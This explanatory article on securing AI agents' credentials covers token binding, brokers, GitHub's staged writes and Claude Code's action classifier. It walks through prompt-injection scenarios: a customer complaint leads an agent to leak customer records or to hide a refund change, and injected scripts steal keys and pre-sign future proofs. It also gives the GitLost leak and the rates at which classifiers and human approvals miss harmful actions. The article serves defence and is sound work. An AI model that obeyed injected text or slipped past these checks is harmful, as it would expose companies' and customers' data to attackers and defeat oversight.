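*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020), published as RFC 8705, describes an older method that uses TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS. Normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key.

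The authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate in the access token's *cnf* field, under the name *x5t#S256* (an X.509 certificate thumbprint made with SHA-256). When the client contacts the service, the service hashes the certificate from the connection and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, the service must reject the request with an "invalid_token" error.

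The certificate only proves that the client holds the key, so the service does not need to check who issued it, and the client can create its own.

The proof is part of the connection, so an attacker has no separate proof to copy, as they would with DPoP. But the service has to decide whether to request a certificate before it sees the token. When a client replaces its certificate, all tokens bound to the old one stop working. Many companies also decrypt traffic at a separate machine in front of the service, which then has to pass the certificate's details on securely. Campbell and colleagues leave the method to each company.

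Certificate binding also conflicts with a broker that decrypts traffic. The broker opens its own connection to the service, so a certificate in the sandbox never reaches the service. A DPoP proof can pass through the broker, but it will fail if the broker replaces a placeholder with the real token, because the script will have calculated *ath*, the proof's hash of the token, from the placeholder. In both cases, the broker has to hold the key and prove possession itself.

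Binding is not yet available for many of the tokens agents use. According to Google Cloud's *Token types*, a company can bind its users' access tokens to certificates, but service accounts use bearer tokens. Anthropic's federation also returns only bearer tokens.

### When the signing key is in the sandbox too

Suppose the invoice service requires DPoP, and the developer puts the access token and its private key in the sandbox. An injected script copies both. With the key, the thief can sign a fresh proof for each request on another machine. Every check in the table then succeeds, so the binding doesn't stop the thief from using the token.

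Fett and colleagues acknowledge that DPoP no longer guarantees security if an attacker can run code alongside the client. The developer has to plan for this situation in an agent's sandbox.

A non-exportable key is safer because it never leaves a security chip or separate program. However, an attacker in the sandbox can still request signed proofs while the agent is running and send them, with the token, to another machine for use there.

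The attacker can also request proofs with future timestamps. If the service accepts each proof for one minute, 60 proofs would cover one type of request at one address for the next hour, even if the developer shut down the sandbox. The *ath* field limits this attack to the current token's lifetime, because nobody can calculate the hash of a token that does not exist yet. The *nonce* limits it further, because the attacker cannot predict the server's next value. Fett and colleagues advise against long-lived bound tokens where the server doesn't supply nonces, so binding does not remove the need for a short lifetime.

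An attacker may not need the client's key, because a script in the sandbox that can obtain an identity token may be able to exchange it for an access token bound to the attacker's own key. Fett and colleagues describe a similar attack in a web browser. The developer therefore has to protect the credential used to request tokens as well as the signing key.

A program outside the sandbox that keeps the key and signs on request is a broker, like ssh-agent. It might as well hold the access token too, so that the agent's code can read neither.

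Binding is still useful with such a broker because it protects the token if the broker fails to keep it secret. If a service reflects the token in its response, the script cannot use the token without the key. If a flaw makes the broker send the token to the wrong host, as in Docker's sandboxes, the attacker also lacks the key. The proof sent with the token names the wrong host's address, so the attacker cannot use that proof at the real service.

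### Session tokens in Managed Agents and Cowork

A service can also bind a token without giving the client a key. The proxy token that Pluto Security decoded in Managed Agents sits in an environment variable, where any script can copy it. It expires four hours after Anthropic issues it.

Pluto Security tried to use the token from another container, and the proxy refused the request, even though the token had the setting "enforce_container_binding" set to "false". The researchers think the proxy compares the caller's network address with the container's ID, and that the setting controls a stricter check that Anthropic has not yet turned on.

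This binding suits a sandbox because an injected script can copy a key from a file but not the container's place in the network. Four hours would be a long lifetime for an ordinary bearer token, but it matters less if a copied token fails outside the container. The method works because Anthropic runs both the containers and the proxy. An outside service such as GitHub often cannot identify which sandbox sent a request.

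Binding a token does not hide its contents. Any script can read the permitted hosts, the organization and session IDs, and whether the organization is subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Pluto Security recommends an opaque token, a random string that reveals nothing by itself. The proxy would then have to look up the session's details instead of reading them from the token.

Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each session has its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The sandbox holds only tokens for that session, and these expire "within hours". Tokens for connectors, which link Claude to outside services, never enter the sandbox.

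A token that lasts for hours gives a thief enough time for most of the shorter attacks in the table above, so the main protection is keeping the more valuable connector tokens outside the sandbox. The Managed Agents token failed in another container, but Anthropic does not say whether a Cowork session token would fail on another machine. A company assessing the risk should assume that a stolen copy would work until it expired.

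## Checking what the agent does with access it cannot read

Expiry and binding protect against an attacker who takes a token and uses it elsewhere, but not against one who gets the agent to make requests, because those requests come from the right sandbox with a valid token. Programmers faced this problem long before AI agents existed.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a folder called SYSX. The compiler wrote to a file in the same folder, called STAT, to record which language features people used. Tymshare's engineers therefore gave the compiler permission to write to SYSX, which ordinary users did not have.

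Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user had learned that SYSX contained a file called BILL, which held Tymshare's billing information, and gave the compiler that name. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX.

Making the compiler reject certain file names would not have worked well. Hardy notes that BILL was not the only sensitive file in SYSX, and that some users might have had a legitimate reason to write output to SYSX. The code had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from both the user and Tymshare, and no way to state which one it was using.

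An injected agent is in much the same position:

| | Tymshare | Billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The agent |
| Its authority | Permission to write to SYSX | The company's GitHub token and database password, used through a broker |
| Attacker's means | A file name | Instructions in a customer's complaint |
| What the system checks | Whether the compiler may write there | Whether the token is valid and permits the request |
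| Harm | Lost billing information | Published customer records |

Hiding the token from the agent doesn't prevent misuse, because the broker attaches it to harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Anthropic notes that the log then shows only a successful, authorized call.

Limiting the agent to what its user may do is not enough either. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack by two conditions:

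(*user*, *resource*) ∉ *R* and (*agent*, *resource*) ∈ *R*

where *R* is the set of permitted accesses. This fits the salesperson who asks an agent for a colleague's salary. But the developer who assigned the billing task may be allowed to read customer records and write to the public documentation, so the first condition is false. The person without permission is the customer, whom neither the database nor GitHub knows about. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers this case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

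*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking both who gave the agent its authority and where the text that led to a request came from. A token can carry information about who granted the authority, but normally contains nothing about the source of the text.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to BILL would have no capability for it to give. Similarly, if the billing agent had a capability for pull requests in the billing repository and none for the documentation, the attacker could not gain access to the documentation by naming it. But the agent would still need to read invoices and write pull requests, and a prompt injection could make it copy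 invoice data into a pull request.

### From the host to the effect

A broker receives each request before adding the credential, so it can check more than the destination. The coarsest check, on the host, is easy to configure because the developer only needs to know which services the agent uses, but it allows everything the token permits at those services.

A finer rule covers a web request's method, such as GET to read or POST to create, and its path, which identifies the item on the site. The company could let its agent read anything in the billing repository but create only pull requests. A broker can also enforce limits that a service's own tokens do not offer. A GitHub token that lets the agent upload a fix also lets it merge pull requests, but merging has its own path, so the broker can refuse it.

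Some services use a single path for every request. GitHub's GraphQL API, for example, accepts both reads and writes at the same path, and the operation is specified in the request's body. A broker has to read the body to tell reads from writes. It can then check the request's structure, such as which fields it contains, and the values in those fields.

The effect of a request is the hardest thing to check. Uploading a file may be routine if the repository is private but is a leak if it is public. The two requests can look almost identical, so the broker has to check whether the repository is public.

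### Checking the values in a call

Choosing which tools an agent has doesn't determine what it may do with them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose the tools, but by default none checked whether the values in a particular call were permitted before running it. Stripe's servers may make further checks that the public code does not show.

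In one demonstration, a compromised model asked to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain made the change, since the tool existed and the account number had the right format. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through a program called ScopeGate, which allows a call only if it passes four tests:

- The developer has listed the tool.
- Any restricted values, such as account numbers, are on an approved list.
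- Any amount of money is within a fixed range.
- The call has an idempotency key, an identifier that prevents a repeated call from taking effect twice, if the developer requires one.

ScopeGate refused the call because the attacker's account was not on the list. The developer has to write the list without the model's help and keep it where the model cannot change it. Otherwise an injection could cause the model to add the attacker's account before requesting the payment.

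ScopeGate blocked all 48 disguised or malformed calls. In another test, a model received the reason for each refusal and tried again over 40 rounds. It made 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate denied them all. An earlier version of ScopeGate accepted an amount of "NaN", a value meaning "not a number". Checking whether NaN is greater than a limit always returns false, so the program treated the amount as within the limit.

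ScopeGate also allowed all ten harmless calls in the test, but ten is too few to show that it rarely refuses harmless calls. A gate that refused one in five would still allow all ten about 11% of the time.

The method suits payments because the merchant knows the correct account in advance. The billing company could also list the permitted repositories, but nobody can list every acceptable bug fix.

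### Anthropic's Git proxy

Claude Code on the web, which runs coding sessions in Anthropic's cloud, checks the repository and branch for Git requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Git inside the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. The proxy verifies this credential and checks the requested operation, including whether a push goes only to the configured branch. It then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

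In the billing task, the proxy would reject an upload to the main branch or to the documentation repository, even if the real token allowed both. This restriction would rarely hinder the agent, since most bug fixes need only one branch. However, checking the branch does not reveal what the files contain, so the proxy would still allow an upload of customer records to the permitted branch.

### CapSeal

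Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a broker that performs only specific kinds of action. The agent never receives a credential. It asks for a handle, a temporary reference to one permitted kind of action, which is similar to Hardy's capability. Each action goes through six stages:

1. **Registration.** The agent's software opens a session through a local connection. The operating system tells the broker which process is calling, so the process cannot claim a false identity.
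2. **Request for a handle.** The agent names the credential it needs and the limits of the intended action, such as POST requests to one path on one host.
3. **Policy decision.** The broker grants the handle, refuses it or requires further approval. If it relies on an outside policy service and gets no answer, it refuses.
4. **Invocation.** The agent sends the handle with its data, a sequence number, a timestamp and a nonce, a value it may use only once. These stop anyone from recording a valid call and sending it again. The broker also checks that the session is active, that the handle has not expired and that the agent has not used up its quota of calls.
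5. **Execution.** The broker checks the details, adds the credential and carries out the action.
6. **Audit.** The broker adds the event to a log protected by cryptography, so that later changes to the log are detectable.

The checks in the fifth stage depend on the type of action. For a web request, the broker checks the method, host and path against the handle and limits the body's size. It rejects any authorization header the agent supplies. This would also block an attacker's key like the one in the Cowork leak. The broker then checks the body against a schema, a description of the fields and types the request may contain.

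For SSH, the handle specifies the server, the user name, how the command must begin and the maximum number of arguments. The broker confirms the server's identity with a stored key and limits how much output it returns. It runs the command itself, because an agent with a forwarded SSH socket could log in and run other commands. Programs that rely on forwarding therefore need changes to work with CapSeal.

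The billing company's policy could grant handles for pull requests in the billing repository and refuse them for the documentation. But the agent asks for its own handles, so a prompt-injected agent could still get and misuse any handle the policy allows.

#### The tests

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. They used prompts that asked for the secret, prompts that asked the agent to use it in a forbidden way, and harmless tasks.

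| Share of trials | Each baseline | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web API key leaked | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leaked | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use of a credential, web or SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Harmless task completed, web or SSH | 1.000 | 1.000 |

CapSeal prevented every leak of the web API key, as a working broker should. The tests do not show that it reduces misuse, because no misuse occurred in the baselines. A useful test would start with attacks that succeed when the broker hides the key but does not check the request, then measure how many still succeed with the checks turned on.

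The checks add very little delay. Over 500 trials, CapSeal raised the median time for a web request from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds. For SSH commands, the median rose by 0.208 milliseconds to 7.678. The servers were local, and the measurements left out the language model, which often takes seconds to write a command. The main drawbacks are the work of writing the rules and the legitimate requests that they refuse.

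### GitHub's staged writes

CapSeal checks each action as the agent requests it. GitHub's Agentic Workflows instead collect the agent's proposed changes and check them after it finishes.

The agent runs with read-only access to GitHub. When it wants to open a pull request or post a comment, it calls a tool that checks the format of the request and adds it to a file. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) shows the tool reporting success at this point, although nothing on GitHub has changed. The agent then exits, and separate jobs process the file.

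One of these jobs runs a second AI agent that looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the workflow stops if this agent finds a threat or if the check itself fails. The second agent has no permission to change anything. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first, so text that deceives one may also deceive the other.

If the proposals pass, a job with write permission takes them through these stages:

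1. It checks their format again.
2. It counts the proposals of each type. If the limit is three issues and the agent proposed five, it rejects all five.
3. It removes dangerous content from the text, including anything that looks like a credential.
4. It removes links to unapproved sites, if the developer has listed the approved ones.
5. It checks the target repository. By default it refuses changes to any repository other than the workflow's own.
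6. It resolves references to items that do not exist yet, such as a comment on an issue the agent has just proposed.
7. It sends the request to GitHub.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists further default limits for code changes: one pull request per run, 100 changed files and 1,024 KB. The job also rejects changes to lists of software packages, instructions for AI agents and the files that define automated jobs. A developer can also restrict the agent to specific files, which in the billing task might be those in the folder for invoice calculation.

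Under this arrangement, an injected agent never has write access, and it exits before it can learn whether its attack worked. A well-behaved agent can't see test results either, and by default these pull requests don't start the repository's automated tests. If the billing fix requires a newer version of a library, the default rules block the change until the developer makes an exception.

#### A leak through a permitted comment

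In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed a leak through GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which it named GitLost. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an outsider only had to post a crafted issue in a public repository. In Noma's demonstration, the agent read a private repository and published its README in a comment on the issue. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak partly to configuration. Limits on the number and target of writes would not have stopped it, because the comment was an ordinary write to an expected place.

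GitHub's October 2026 specification lists this type of leak as a threat and describes a default rule that keeps data from private repositories out of public ones unless the workflow's owner opts out. The rule depends on where the data came from, which a check of the comment alone cannot determine. The rule also blocks harmless uses, such as having an agent summarize private development work for a public changelog.

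GitHub can also restrict what the agent reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter based on an author's relationship to the repository and whether anyone trusted has reviewed the text. The filter could hide a stranger's issue from the agent. It might not help in the billing task, because the customer's complaint appears under the name of the trusted developer who pasted it into the bug report.

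### A model that judges actions

Rules about paths and fields cannot anticipate every harmful effect, so in Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model also reviews riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. An attacker's text therefore cannot influence the classifier directly. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does.

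The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure runs from about 9% to 30%.

The independent study *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because the classifier did not review file edits. Anthropic lets Claude edit files in the project folder without review because developers can inspect and reverse those changes later.

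Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, and by August 2026 the classifier checked whether an upload or pull request was going to a public, private or trusted repository. A wrong refusal usually does little harm, because Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

### Human approval

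Claude Code originally asked the user to approve most actions, and users approved about 93% of the prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts pay less attention to each one. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

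Better evidence comes from an experiment for which Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were joining an ordinary coding study. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

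Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also working on someone else's project, so they had less to lose than a developer using their own computer. But that would not explain why they became less careful as the session went on.

People seem to look more closely at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. Approval is therefore most useful for a few important decisions that a person can understand, such as merging a fix, deleting a database or publishing something. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

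Other checks can reduce how often an agent asks for permission. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts can still delay work, because an agent that needs approval at midnight may wait until morning.

### One harmful request through every check

Suppose the billing company's agents also update its public documentation, so their GitHub token covers both the documentation repository and the private billing repository. An agent follows instructions in the customer's complaint to look up 300 customers and put their records in the description of a pull request on the documentation repository. The table shows what each check would do on its own.

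| Check | The harmful request | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, short-lived, bound token | Passes, because it comes from the right session | Little |
| Host | Passes, because the agent needs GitHub | Use of unlisted services |
| Method and path, for any repository | Passes, because the agent may open pull requests | Other types of change |
| Method and path, for the billing repository only | Stops | Fixes that involve other repositories |
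| Structure of the body | Passes, because a description can contain any text | Requests with unexpected fields |
| Search for credentials in the body | Passes, because customer records are not credentials | Text that resembles a credential |
| Anthropic's Git proxy | Stops the upload of the branch that the pull request needs | Work on several branches |
| CapSeal | Stops if the policy grants handles only for the billing repository | Programs that need SSH forwarding or unlisted requests |
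| GitHub's staged writes | Stops, because the target is another repository | Test results while the agent is working |
| Classifier that judges actions | Probably stops, because private data would become public | A few harmless actions |
| Approval of every command | May well pass if the user has already seen many prompts | Time and unattended work |
| Review before merging | Passes, because the records are public as soon as the pull request opens | A colleague's time |

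The rule that names the billing repository is the simplest way to stop this request, and it barely restricts a task that needs only one repository. If the agent also had to update the manual, the company would have to allow the documentation repository, and the rule would no longer stop the request. A person could still stop the leak by reviewing the pull request before the agent opens it.

The attacker could also use the complaint to persuade the agent to do something the rules allow, such as including a small change in its fix that sends certain refunds to the wrong account. The pull request would go to the right repository and branch, and change only the files that calculate invoices. An automated check for malicious code might catch the change. Otherwise, the company depends on a reviewer who understands the billing program well enough to ask why a fix for wrong totals affects refunds.
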